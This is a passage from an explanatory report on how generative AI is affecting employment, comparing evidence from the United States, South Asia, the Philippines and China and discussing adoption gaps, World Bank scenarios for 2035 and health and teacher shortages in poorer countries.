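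Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, compared employers by how much AI they had adopted, instead of comparing jobs. Firms and industries that had adopted more AI showed no reduction in job adverts, and AI did not seem to explain even a modest part of the national slowdown. But firms that buy new technology are often growing anyway, and that growth could hide the jobs that AI made unnecessary. Liu and Webber also looked only at total adverts, and say their results don't rule out losses in particular occupations.

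In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to government records of people's work. In the 2025 version of their study, they found no significant effect on earnings or hours. Their data ended in 2024, before companies had AI that could complete long tasks by itself. The Yale Budget Lab tracks whether the mix of occupations in the United States is changing unusually fast, and by 2025 it had found no widespread disruption.

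Brynjolfsson and colleagues' first finding is that there is no sign of economy-wide displacement, and they cite the Yale work in support. Newspaper accounts of the study often leave this finding out. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The studies that find an effect and those that find none therefore agree about the workforce as a whole and disagree mostly about its youngest members.

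Some economists think even the narrower claim goes too far. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of recent studies, finds the evidence inconclusive and concludes that it is too early to claim harm to particular groups.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

When ChatGPT was released, the US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly, and companies that had hired heavily as the pandemic eased were starting to cut back. Either could have reduced hiring in exposed jobs on its own, which makes AI's effect hard for researchers to isolate.

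Higher interest rates may well have contributed to the shortfall among young workers early on, but they are a poor explanation for the later decline. Higher rates make it more expensive to borrow and expand, which often affects technology companies, and these companies employ many young programmers, whose jobs are highly exposed to AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the shortfall remains when technology firms and computing jobs are left out, and also after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. They also find that the shortfall was still widening in mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

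Over-hiring is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, confirm that after ChatGPT's release, adverts for junior staff in exposed occupations fell considerably more than adverts for senior staff. But the gap opened in 2021–22, during the recovery from the pandemic, with no change when ChatGPT was released. Once they accounted for how suitable each job was for remote work, the difference that a before-and-after comparison would have attributed to ChatGPT disappeared.

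The payroll study partly answers this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that more and less exposed jobs were already on different paths during the pandemic. But by November 2022, the more exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the less exposed ones, and they have since fallen below it. An end to over-hiring would explain the return to that position, but not a further fall lasting three and a half years. The result also holds after adjusting for remote work. Cerina and colleagues studied job adverts rather than payrolls, which may explain some of the disagreement, but it remains unresolved.

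The shortfall shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for how much education each occupation requires. Graduates may be having a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI. Equally, AI may be best at what graduates learn, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The shortfall is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so 19% is probably too high for young Americans in general.

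The pandemic is the most troublesome rival explanation for the differences between countries. Rich countries have many more jobs that people can do from home, so a boom and bust in hiring for those jobs would have hit them hardest even without ChatGPT. AMRO, an economic research office serving East and South-East Asian governments, lists controls for exposure and interest rates in its summary of the 84-country study, but none for remote work. The advert data also start only in 2021, during the recovery, so the "before" period is unusual.

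However, the gap in rich countries kept growing, and it is larger where people use AI more. So there is fairly good evidence that demand for replaceable workers fell in high-income countries before it fell elsewhere, at least for jobs that employers advertise online. The evidence that AI was the main reason is weaker. Data ending in 2025 also cannot show that poorer countries will follow, as the word "first" implies.

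### Layoffs in late 2026

Layoffs are a poor guide to displacement, though they attract the most attention. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in an economy where employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month.

The count includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which is how most of the decline in the payroll data happened. It may also include cuts that AI didn't cause, because a chief executive might rather blame AI than admit that sales are weak.

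Monthly figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, show how unreliable these explanations can be. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total. In October they blamed it for 1,265, the fewest of the year. AI did not become less capable over the summer, so the fall must have another cause, such as the timing of a few large announcements or a change in the reasons companies prefer to give. The firm's Andy Challenger has also suggested that the money for jobs is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the jobs themselves. A company that lays off staff to pay for data centres has cut jobs because of AI, even though no software has taken over their tasks.

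Goldman's own model gives a better idea of the size of the effect. As of June 2026, its estimate was a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects. That is roughly 130,000 jobs a year, less than 0.1% of American employment. Lichtenberg also reports that employment has grown more slowly in industries that use more AI, with losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

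The losses may be spreading. In August, Goldman described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". In a late October memo, the bank also pointed to finance, telecoms and administrative services, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

AI has also created work in the United States, much of it in construction. Goldman estimates that since 2022, construction jobs linked to data centres have grown by 319,000 more than the general trend in construction. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 208,000 layoffs, because it is an estimate relative to a trend, while the layoff figure is a partial count of announcements. The construction jobs will end when the data centres are finished, and a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to be hired for one.

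The change is easier to see among new graduates. Their unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University. AI is one plausible cause among several. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that, among people who have already lost a job, those aged 35 and over are suffering most. Employers seem to be turning away young applicants, while older workers who are laid off seem to have a harder time finding another job.

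Companies are neither hiring nor firing much, and Goldman expects that to last another year (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). The bank nevertheless thinks AI could eventually displace one worker in 11. Its economist Joseph Briggs argues that companies have historically waited for recessions to lay off workers because of automation (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers*). If he is right, job losses have been small so far partly because of the timing of the business cycle, and a recession could increase them quickly even if AI improved no further. American employment fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected it to grow by 90,000, but one weak month is not a recession and the figure doesn't show whether AI was the cause.

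## Which jobs in poorer countries are at risk early?

The jobs most at risk are office jobs, especially those that serve companies abroad, such as answering customers' calls, keeping accounts or writing routine software. Hiring another firm, often in another country, to do office work is called *business process outsourcing*. These outsourced jobs are the main exception to the pattern of rich countries losing jobs first, because a manager in Chicago can decide to automate work that people do in Manila. Employers in South Asia already seem to be recruiting less for these jobs than they otherwise would, but outsourcing firms in the Philippines are still adding staff.

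### How a job in Manila can depend on a decision in Chicago

Suppose an American insurer pays a firm in Manila to answer its customers' calls. The insurer buys software that can handle most of the calls, and halves the contract when it comes up for renewal. Agents in Manila lose their jobs even though no company in the Philippines has adopted AI. Unreliable electricity and slow internet may delay AI elsewhere in the economy, but they don't protect these agents, because the American insurer runs the software. Jacobs (2024) made an early version of this argument in *How Generative AI is Changing the Global South's IT Services Sector*, warning that countries could automate IT work they had outsourced and bring it home.

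The Manila firm might instead buy the software itself, keep the contract and answer the same calls with fewer people. Agents lose jobs whichever company buys the software, but the Philippines keeps the export revenue only if the Manila firm does.

Multinationals generally sent routine work abroad and kept complex work at home, according to IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?*, and routine work is usually easier to automate. Low wages offer the offshored jobs some protection. Replacing an American call-centre agent saves an insurer much more than replacing a Filipino one, so call centres in the United States might still shrink first.

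A country that specialises in this work can be about as exposed as a rich one. Fortune (2025) reported that the IMF put 14% of the Philippine workforce at risk of replacement by AI. That is close to the World Bank's figure for high-income countries, but the two institutions use different methods, so the match may be partly coincidence.

### Hiring in South Asia

The best evidence comes from online job adverts. Using data on 196,202 South Asian firms, the World Bank found in its 2026 report that adverts fell by 1.6% after the release of ChatGPT. The effect was larger in the South Asian offices of foreign multinationals and smaller in local firms without foreign customers. The bank attributes this difference to the ease with which a multinational can move automated tasks from one country to another. But it notes that local firms have been slower to adopt AI, which could produce the same pattern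 without any work leaving the region.

The report also gives a much larger figure: monthly adverts fell by about 20% in the white-collar jobs that are most exposed and easiest to replace. This comes from the World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025), which analysed 28 million adverts from August 2020 to February 2025. The economists used a form of difference-in-differences:

ln(*y*) = *β* × *after* × *exposure* + occupation effect + month effect + error

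Here *y* is the number of adverts for an occupation in a given month, and *after* is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. The occupation effect accounts for some jobs always having more adverts than others, and the month effect accounts for changes in hiring that affect every job at once. Once these are accounted for, *β* is the extra change in adverts for more exposed jobs. The economists also let *β* vary with the IMF's complementarity score. Among exposed jobs, adverts fell for those with low complementarity, such as software developers and call-centre agents, but not for those with high complementarity, such as teachers and lawyers.

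The bank's main results for South Asia compare different things:

| What the bank compared | Difference after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|
| More exposed firms with less exposed firms | 1.6% fewer adverts |
| The most exposed and replaceable white-collar jobs with less exposed jobs | about 20% fewer adverts |
| Call-centre agents with machine operators | 24% fewer adverts |
| Entry-level jobs as exposed as a software developer's with those as exposed as an electrician's | adverts grew 21% more slowly |
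| Business services jobs with all other jobs | adverts grew 35% more slowly |

The 1.6% figure counts all the adverts each firm posts, and compares a firm that is more exposed than three quarters of the others with one that is more exposed than only a quarter. The 20% figure covers a small group of occupations, so the two can both be right. Suppose a firm in Bengaluru posts 100 adverts a month, eight of them for call-centre agents. If adverts for agents fall by 20% and the rest stay the same, the firm's total falls by 1.6%. The 20% figure is also not comparable with the 5.8% fall in high-income countries, because that estimate covers the more replaceable half of all occupations, not just the extreme cases.

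Adverts for the most exposed and replaceable jobs grew by an average of 41%, compared with 96% for the least exposed jobs, so the "fall" in these results is relative to the less exposed jobs. Some of the growth may reflect changes in which adverts Lightcast collects. *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge, 2026), a set of slides based on the study, refers to "job losses" in outsourcing, but the evidence for this is about adverts, not people losing their jobs.

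As in the United States, junior workers seem to have fared worst. The bank found a slowdown in entry-level jobs but no change in senior ones. Jobs requiring only secondary education also lost ground, but those requiring a degree did not. As in the 84-country study, the adverts leave out online freelancing, which employs many young South Asians with moderate skills.

As in the Census Bureau's American figures, the drop came almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is suspiciously early for AI to have caused it. India's software industry depends on foreign clients, some of which were already cutting back after over-hiring, and the equation above doesn't adjust for that. The data also mostly cover white-collar jobs in Indian cities, so we can learn little from them about Nepal or Bangladesh, and they end before the release of the much more capable models of the past year and a half.

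In India, there is better evidence that suppliers are automating their own work than that foreign clients are cancelling contracts, although the second possibility gets most of the attention. Technology services exports kept growing rapidly until at least mid-2025, even as hiring slowed. If clients had been taking large amounts of work back, exports should have weakened. The bank also sees early signs that Indian firms are producing more with fewer recruits.

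### Hiring in China

AI can also reduce hiring in a middle-income country when employers there adopt it. The World Bank cites a study of Chinese online job adverts from 2018 to 2024 that found "nontrivial displacement effects" from generative AI. Entry-level jobs, well-paid jobs and highly educated workers were hit hardest, especially in larger and more economically advanced cities. China has no English-language call-centre industry on the scale of the Philippines', so the most likely cause is Chinese employers' own use of AI.

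Comparing China with South Asia suggests that education does not reliably protect workers. Highly educated workers lost most in China, while in South Asia the losses were in jobs open to people who had only finished school. Entry-level workers did badly in both places.

### Philippine call centres are still growing

The Philippine outsourcing industry was still adding jobs in 2025, although it should be one of the first to lose them to AI. About 70% of its work comes from North America, according to CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026), and most of its staff work in contact centres. The industry added about 80,000 jobs in 2025, bringing the total to roughly 1.9 million, and its trade association expected nearly 1.97 million in 2026, according to SunStar's *IT-BPM eyes $42B exports, near 2 million jobs in 2026*.

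The economist Torsten Slok sees this as evidence that AI has not displaced offshore workers. Fortune reported in August 2026 that he also pointed to unemployment, which fell from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines between 2021 and July 2026, and from around 7% to 6% in India. But unemployment is a poor test, because the pandemic had raised it in 2021 and outsourcing employs only about 4% of Filipino workers. If 100,000 of them lost their jobs, the national unemployment rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points.

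The employment figures are better evidence, but they look less reassuring over a longer period. Outsourcing employment in the Philippines has nearly doubled in ten years, growing by roughly 7% a year on average, but in 2025 it grew by about 4%. AI need not be the reason for the slowdown, because large industries usually grow more slowly than small ones.

In July 2026 the trade association cut its targets for 2028, blaming AI and foreign competition, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026). It now expects between 1.85 million and 2.14 million workers, so its worst case is a loss of about 50,000 jobs from the 2025 level. In that case, revenue would still rise from $40 billion to $43.3 billion, and revenue per worker would rise by about 11%, roughly the same as in the best case. Inflation over three years could account for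 much of that 11%, but the association is clearly planning for the possibility that business will grow without adding jobs.

The cut is weak evidence of harm from AI. Reaching the old target of 2.5 million workers would have required growth of 9.6% a year from 2025, the economist JC Punongbayan calculates in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The new best case requires about 4%, close to the industry's recent growth. He thinks the association was partly correcting an unrealistic goal. He also points out that American politicians want to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad, and clients may put off expanding in the Philippines until they know what the rules will be.

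A rising total can also hide jobs that AI has taken. The association's head, Jack Madrid, has said employers have already automated some jobs and moved many of the affected staff to other roles, according to People Matters. A 2024 survey by the association estimated that about 8% of firms had cut staff, probably because of automation. Unions say companies have put thousands of workers on "floating status", meaning they have no assignment, according to Nearshore Americas. But the cases it describes don't show that AI was responsible. Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company, reportedly cited poor performance when it put about 400 people in Cebu on floating status.

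Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO* notes that nobody has published employment by age for Philippine outsourcing. This is the most useful missing figure, because in the United States losses among young workers did not show up in total employment, and the same could be happening in Manila.

### Why a small number of jobs matters

Few people in poorer countries have jobs like these, but the jobs are unusually good. Paul Ponce, a call-centre agent in Greater Manila, told CNA that his work had paid for his four children's private schooling and that the family could now afford to buy a house. In South Asia, about 7% of jobs are both highly exposed and easy to replace, but they account for about 14% of wages, going by the figures in *Jobs, AI, and Trade*. Around 90% of the region's workers work informally, so someone who loses a salaried office job may well have to choose between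 unemployment and a much worse job.

IT and outsourcing also matter to whole economies. In India, they provided 5.4 million jobs in 2023, roughly 1% of the workforce, and 7.5% of national income. In Kenya, finance, professional services, and information and communication technology provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank. The Kenyan figures cover much more than outsourcing, and they measure these services' past contribution, not whether AI is now taking jobs in Nairobi.

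Graduates have the most to lose in countries that create few other jobs for them. The bank is particularly worried about parts of the Middle East and North Africa, where youth unemployment exceeds 25–30% in some countries and many of the unemployed are educated. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have tried to become regional centres for exporting services. If firms there stop recruiting, young people who studied for office careers will be left waiting for openings.

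In South Asia, unlike in rich countries, men are more exposed to AI than women. Only 32% of the region's women were in the labour force in 2023, compared with 77% of men, and the women who work are more likely to be in farming and other low-productivity jobs. Office work could give many more women a way into decent employment, so AI may harm South Asian women mostly by removing jobs they could have taken later.

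Hiring fewer beginners could also leave firms with fewer experts later. A call-centre agent might begin with password resets and eventually handle disputed insurance claims. If software takes over the password resets, firms will have to train people for the harder work in some other way. Punongbayan suggests paid apprenticeships, but a firm may be reluctant to pay for training if its competitors can hire the trainees afterwards.

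### Does AI close off growth led by services?

Many countries became richer by moving workers from farms to factories and only later into offices. India and the Philippines have relied more than most on selling services abroad. Philippine exports of digitally delivered services rose from $4.2 billion in 2005 to $29.4 billion in 2023, according to Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025). Other countries hoped to copy this success because a call centre needs much less capital than a car plant and doesn't need a port.

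AI threatens this route because it competes with the low-wage office work these countries sell. Foreign clients may no longer need the first generation of bookkeepers that a country is only now training. The World Bank calls this risk "premature de-professionalization", meaning that a country loses professional jobs before it has developed many of them. AI also takes a lot of capital to produce, so it could shift the advantage in services towards countries that have capital. The worst affected might be countries with hardly any outsourcing today, because the industry might never develop there and the loss would not show up as layoffs.

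The sectors most exposed to AI have employed a growing share of workers in poorer countries, but almost all of this growth happened before generative AI was in common use. According to the World Bank, the share of workers in these sectors rose in low- and middle-income countries between 2012 and 2023, while the share in the least exposed sectors fell. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so the trend shows how much these sectors were contributing to employment but gives little indication of whether they will continue to grow.

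Translation is a better reason for optimism. An accountant in Senegal who speaks French but no German could use AI to work for a client in Munich. Service workers would have far more possible customers, and a country would no longer need a large English-speaking population to export services. *The Unexpected Consequences of GenAI for Globalization*, published by the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, makes this case for Japan's service workers and adds that less skilled workers gain most from AI assistance. International trade in digital services has grown quickly, though the World Bank says nobody has yet shown that AI is the cause.

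Translation would help some countries more than others. India and the Philippines would lose some of the advantage they get from speaking English. Software that can translate an accountant's letters can probably also do some of the accounting, so the new market may be smaller than it looks.

Whether AI assistance preserves jobs depends on how much extra work it attracts. The World Bank cites a study in which AI helped customer-support agents get 15% more done. A call centre with that gain could handle the same number of problems with about 13% fewer agents (1 − 1/1.15), and would need 15% more work to keep them all. Lower prices might bring in that much new business, particularly from small companies that couldn't afford a call centre before. For 2026, the Philippine contact-centre association expected revenue to grow by about 5% and employment by about 3%, according to Manila Bulletin's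 *Philippine contact center industry seen growing beyond $35 billion in 2026* (2026). If that forecast is right, demand is still growing faster than productivity, but not by much.

Studies disagree about how AI affects offshoring. According to the World Bank, Stapleton and O'Kane (2021) found that AI increased offshoring to developing countries by making firms more productive, while Bastos and Nayyar (2026) found no measurable effect. Betai and Chen (2026), in *Automation without Borders*, found a negative effect on outsourcing through online platforms. The results may differ partly because the studies could observe different things. The 2021 paper came out before ChatGPT, so it can't have measured the effects of generative AI. Clients on an online platform can stop hiring a freelance translator at any time, while a bank with a five-year call-centre contract has to wait. If this delay explains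 the difference, the losses on online platforms are an early sign of losses in call centres as their contracts expire.

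## How long could the gap between rich and poor countries last?

The gap in job disruption between rich and poor countries will probably last a few years in offices and several decades across whole economies, unless robots can do manual work cheaply. Disruption is low in poorer countries today because few people there do work that AI could take over, and few employers use AI in ways that replace anyone. The mix of jobs changes slowly, but the use of AI is already rising fast.

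### Who uses AI now?

In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, according to the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. The share was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Internet users in high-income countries were therefore about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, although jobs in high-income countries are only about three times as exposed to AI as jobs in low-income ones.

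These figures are rough. They count internet addresses and devices, so a person with a phone and a laptop may count twice, which probably inflates the share in rich countries most. They also understate use in China and leave out everyone who is offline. According to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, some 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa are offline, or roughly 60% of the population.

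Microsoft has more recent estimates, which cover all generative AI products but sort countries only into a richer "Global North" and a poorer "Global South". It uses data from its own products to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI in a given period. In the second half of 2025, the share was 24.7% in the North and 14.1% in the South (Microsoft, *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, 2026). These figures rose to 27.5% and 15.4% in the first quarter of 2026 (Microsoft, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*, 2026), and to 28.8% and 16.2% in the second quarter, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026).

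Microsoft says the divide is widening. The gap has grown from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points, but the South's rate has stayed at about 56% or 57% of the North's. At its latest pace of 0.8 points a quarter, the South would reach the North's current rate in about four years, though the North's rate will have risen by then.

Counts of users also don't measure how much each person uses AI. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* reports that use of Anthropic's Claude per working-age person was about four times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones. IT workers and teachers accounted for nearly three quarters of the use in middle-income countries. There was too little data from low-income countries to analyse.

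Displacement depends more on what employers do. In Kenya and Nigeria, fewer than 5% of formal firms with at least five workers used AI in 2022. By 2025 about 40% did, according to the World Bank's survey, much the same as in the United States. But a firm counts as using AI even if its owner only asks a chatbot to draft an advert. In the same survey, among firms with 20 or more workers, 42% in the United States used AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, or used AI to automate a process, compared with an average of 14% in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. The gap among smaller firms was much narrower. So poorer countries are furthest behind in larger firms' use of agents and automation, which is the use most likely to displace office workers.

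### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

High-income countries began using the steam engine about 80 years before lower-income countries adopted it widely. The lag was about 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. ChatGPT reached 3% of the population in developing countries five months after it did in rich ones, compared with six years for the internet.

The lags of 80, 40 and 20 years and five months are not directly comparable. The bank gives the internet a lag of 20 years on one measure and six on another, so the result depends heavily on how many people must use a technology before it counts as having arrived, and 3% is a low threshold. ChatGPT also had an easier start because it runs on phones that people already owned. The bank takes the older lags partly from a 2018 paper by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, "If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere,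 Why Has Income Diverged?" Judging by the bank's surveys, part of the answer is that firms in poorer countries get new technology but use it less intensively.

Some obstacles to using AI more intensively could disappear quickly. Firms mostly blame a lack of knowledge and high costs for their limited use. The price of using advanced models has fallen a lot, which also means that low wages protect office workers less from being replaced by AI. Knowledge can spread within months. In one study of start-ups in middle- and high-income countries, adoption rose by 44% when the researchers told founders how other firms had used AI successfully.

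Other obstacles will last longer. Well-managed firms and exporters are more likely to adopt AI, but most firms don't become well managed or start exporting within a year or two. Electricity and internet networks also take years to build. Nearly 90% of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. A self-employed market trader has no employer to lay her off, but she may lose customers to a competitor who uses AI well.

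### The World Bank's scenarios for 2035

The bank has projected exposure and adoption separately:

| Scenario | Main assumption | Result in low- and middle-income countries by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate progress | 2.5% of the remaining unexposed occupations become exposed each year | 25% of jobs exposed |
| Moderate progress and a changing job mix | The same, and the job mix comes to match that of rich countries within 40 years | Just over 30% of jobs exposed |
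| Advanced progress | 10% of the remaining unexposed occupations become exposed each year | More than 50% of jobs exposed |
| Baseline adoption | AI spreads as the internet did, reaching 75% of people by 2055 (95% in rich countries) | Adoption more than 10 times the 2025 level |
| Gap-closing adoption | Adoption rises in a straight line to 95% everywhere by 2055 | Adoption nearly 20 times the 2025 level |

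For exposure, the bank ranks occupations by how well AI can do them and works down the list at a fixed rate:

*U*ₜ = *U*₀ × (1 − *r*)ᵗ

*U*₀ is the share of occupations that are unexposed today, *r* is the yearly rate at which unexposed occupations become exposed, and *U*ₜ is the share still unexposed after *t* years. In the advanced scenario, 75% of occupations are exposed by 2035, which implies that about 72% are unexposed now. After ten years, that share would fall to 25% at a rate of 10% a year, or to 56% at the moderate scenario's rate of 2.5%. The moderate scenario therefore has about 44% of occupations exposed. Only 25% of workers in poorer countries are exposed in that scenario, because so many of them farm or do other manual jobs near the bottom of the list.

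The bank describes the advanced scenario as one with breakthroughs in robotics, but the calculation doesn't include robots or their cost. It only goes down the same list four times as fast.

The adoption scenarios have a different weakness, a very low starting point. The straight line to 95% reaches roughly a third of the population in 2035. If that is nearly 20 times the 2025 level, the bank must have started from a little under 2%. It counted only ChatGPT users, and estimated those from mobile traffic. Microsoft's figure for the South is 16.2% of people aged 15 to 64, or about a tenth of the whole population, which is several times the bank's figure. If Microsoft's 16.2% kept rising by 0.8 percentage points a quarter, it would reach 45% by mid-2035, or about 30% of the whole population. That is close to the gap-closing scenario, but the bank thinks the baseline is more likely, in which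 the gap in adoption between rich and poorer countries widens from 24 percentage points to 46.

The bank concludes that adoption will matter more than technical progress, because adoption could grow twentyfold and exposure by much less. This comparison understates the importance of technical progress, because exposure starts at about a fifth of jobs and can't rise more than fivefold, while adoption starts near zero and has more room to multiply. AI displaces workers only if it can do their jobs and employers adopt it.

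### Could AI reach manual work by 2035?

It could, but robots would have to improve faster than the World Bank expects. The bank considers moderate progress the most likely scenario. Its advanced scenario depends on breakthroughs in AI built into robots that sense and respond to their surroundings, which the bank calls the next frontier for the technology.

Most manual work in poor countries is harder for a robot than work on a production line. A car factory has level floors, reliable power and parts that are all the same shape, while a robot weeding cassava would have none of these.

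Cost is a further obstacle. Someone has to buy, ship, power and repair every robot, so robots will probably spread more like earlier machines than like ChatGPT. Where farm wages are very low, a robot has to be extremely cheap to be worth buying. A farm job could therefore become exposed to automation by 2035 but still be done by people for decades.

Factory workers in poorer countries have less protection, because robots elsewhere could take their jobs. The World Bank warns that more capable robots may make cheap labour less of an advantage in manufacturing, which would make it harder for some countries to create jobs through exports. As with call centres, a company abroad would make the decision to automate.

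### Does low exposure protect anyone?

The IMF's Kristalina Georgieva thinks AI's effect on jobs in poorer countries is only delayed. She called AI a "slow-moving tsunami" for the labour market and said poorer countries are less exposed because they are adopting it more slowly, not because they are better protected, allAfrica reported. The World Bank instead emphasises that most people in developing countries do manual work, so AI is more likely to help workers than displace them at first. The delay could end within a few years if Georgieva is right, or last for decades if the bank is.

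The exposure figures differ because rich and poor countries have different mixes of jobs, not because some adopt AI more slowly. Even if employers everywhere adopted AI fully, the share of jobs they could automate in poorer countries would be only about a third of the share in rich ones. Slow adoption helps to explain why job losses so far have been so few, and well below the share of jobs that employers could automate.

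Whether workers are protected from AI, and for how long, therefore depends on their jobs. Only slow adoption protects a bookkeeper in Lagos, and it may not last the decade. A chatbot would not replace a farmer outside the city even if every employer in Nigeria had one.

### Is it better to go second?

A later start has some advantages. Governments can see which retraining schemes work elsewhere, and firms can buy better AI for less money. But poorer countries are likely to gain less from AI, and they have fewer resources to support workers who lose their jobs.

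Economists often project the gains with a method that Daron Acemoglu applied to AI. In simplified form:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks AI can do × share of those tasks for which firms use it × average saving on each

Suppose AI can do 30% of the tasks in a rich country, and firms use it for half of those tasks and save 20% on each. The gain is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3%. In a poorer country where AI can do 20% of tasks and firms use it for a quarter of them, the same saving produces a gain of 1%. These numbers are invented, but the World Bank finds a similar pattern across 52 countries, with expected gains in advanced economies more than double those in emerging and developing ones. It attributes about two thirds of the difference to adoption and one third to exposure.

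Estimates of the gains from AI vary widely. Acemoglu estimates a gain of only 0.66% over ten years for the United States. In the bank's most optimistic case, AI would raise average potential growth (the rate an economy can sustain without overheating) in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing economies would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3.

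That case is no longer realistic as an average for the decade. If potential growth in advanced economies was about 1.2% for the first seven years, it would have to exceed 9% in each of the last three to reach that average. The least optimistic case, 1.3%, would hardly change their position relative to poorer countries. Georgieva also estimated a smaller difference for Asia, where she said AI could add 0.5 to 1 percentage point to growth in advanced economies and 0.2 to 0.8 in emerging ones. Rich countries will probably gain more because they are more exposed to AI and adopt it more, but nobody knows how much more.

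Poor countries' weaker safety nets are easier to document. Workers and employers pay into *social insurance* schemes, such as pensions and unemployment pay, but in many low- and middle-income countries 60–80% of workers are outside the formal system. Three out of four people in low-income countries would receive no benefits if they lost their jobs. Low-income countries spend 1.6% of national income on social protection, compared with 6.4% in upper-middle-income countries.

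The workers most exposed to AI are better covered than these averages suggest, because such schemes were designed for office staff in formal jobs. But pensions, health cover and paid leave usually come with a particular job. A bank clerk replaced by software can lose her salary and health insurance in the same week, and her next job is likely to be informal. Georgieva also warned that governments may collect less tax as companies rely more on capital and less on labour, which would leave less money to help workers who lose their jobs.

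Delay is useful only if governments spend the time preparing. In Rwanda, EjoHeza, a savings scheme that lets people keep the same account when they change jobs, took five years to reach 3 million savers. That is longer than the South's lag in using generative AI at the current pace of adoption. Togo could send emergency cash to informal workers by phone in April 2020 only because mobile money was already widespread there. The need for jobs is also growing. The World Bank expects 1.2 billion young people in emerging markets to reach working age over the next decade, but only about 420 million new jobs. By mid-2026, more than 80 countries had published national AI strategies, including only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda.

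## Why might AI fill shortages instead of displacing workers?

AI is unlikely to displace workers where demand for a service exceeds what the staff can provide, because they can use the time it saves to help people who would otherwise go without. Many clinics, schools and farm advisory services in low-income countries are in this position. But some of these countries also have trained nurses and doctors who can't find paid work, so the shortage is often of money for salaries. Spending on AI then competes with hiring them.

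### How large are the shortages?

The world will be short of 11.1 million health workers by 2030, mostly in low- and lower-middle-income countries, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) summary *Health workforce*. The 2022 forecast was 10 million, and WHO's *Key publications* attributes the increase to slower progress. About half of the shortage is in Africa. The continent had 5.72 million health workers in 2024, 46% of the number needed, according to WHO's *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026). That implies a gap of about 6.7 million, which WHO expects to shrink to 5.85 million by 2030.

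These figures depend heavily on the target they are measured against. *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (2026), a study in *The Lancet Public Health*, estimated the minimum staff a country would need to score 80 out of 100 on an index of health coverage. By that standard, the world needs 7.1 million more doctors and 23.9 million more nurses and midwives, nearly three times WHO's total.

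Differences between countries depend less on such choices. The study's least developed group of countries has 3.8 doctors per 10,000 people, and its most developed group has 33.7. Only community health workers, who have much less training than nurses, are more common in the least developed countries, with 9.9 per 10,000 people compared with 0.4 in the most developed. Some specialists are almost absent from low-income countries, where the World Bank counts fewer than 1,000 radiologists (the doctors who interpret scans) in total. That is about one per million people, when the usual minimum is 100 per million.

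The standard estimate of the teacher shortage comes from the *Global Report on Teachers*, by the Teacher Task Force and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education. It projects a shortage of 44 million primary and secondary teachers by 2030, including 15 million in sub-Saharan Africa. That is down from the 69 million UNESCO projected in 2016, but it is still about half the size of the existing teaching workforce, according to the Teacher Task Force. Education International's *Education leaders call for urgent action to address global crisis* (2025) gives a total of 50 million because it includes teachers of younger children.

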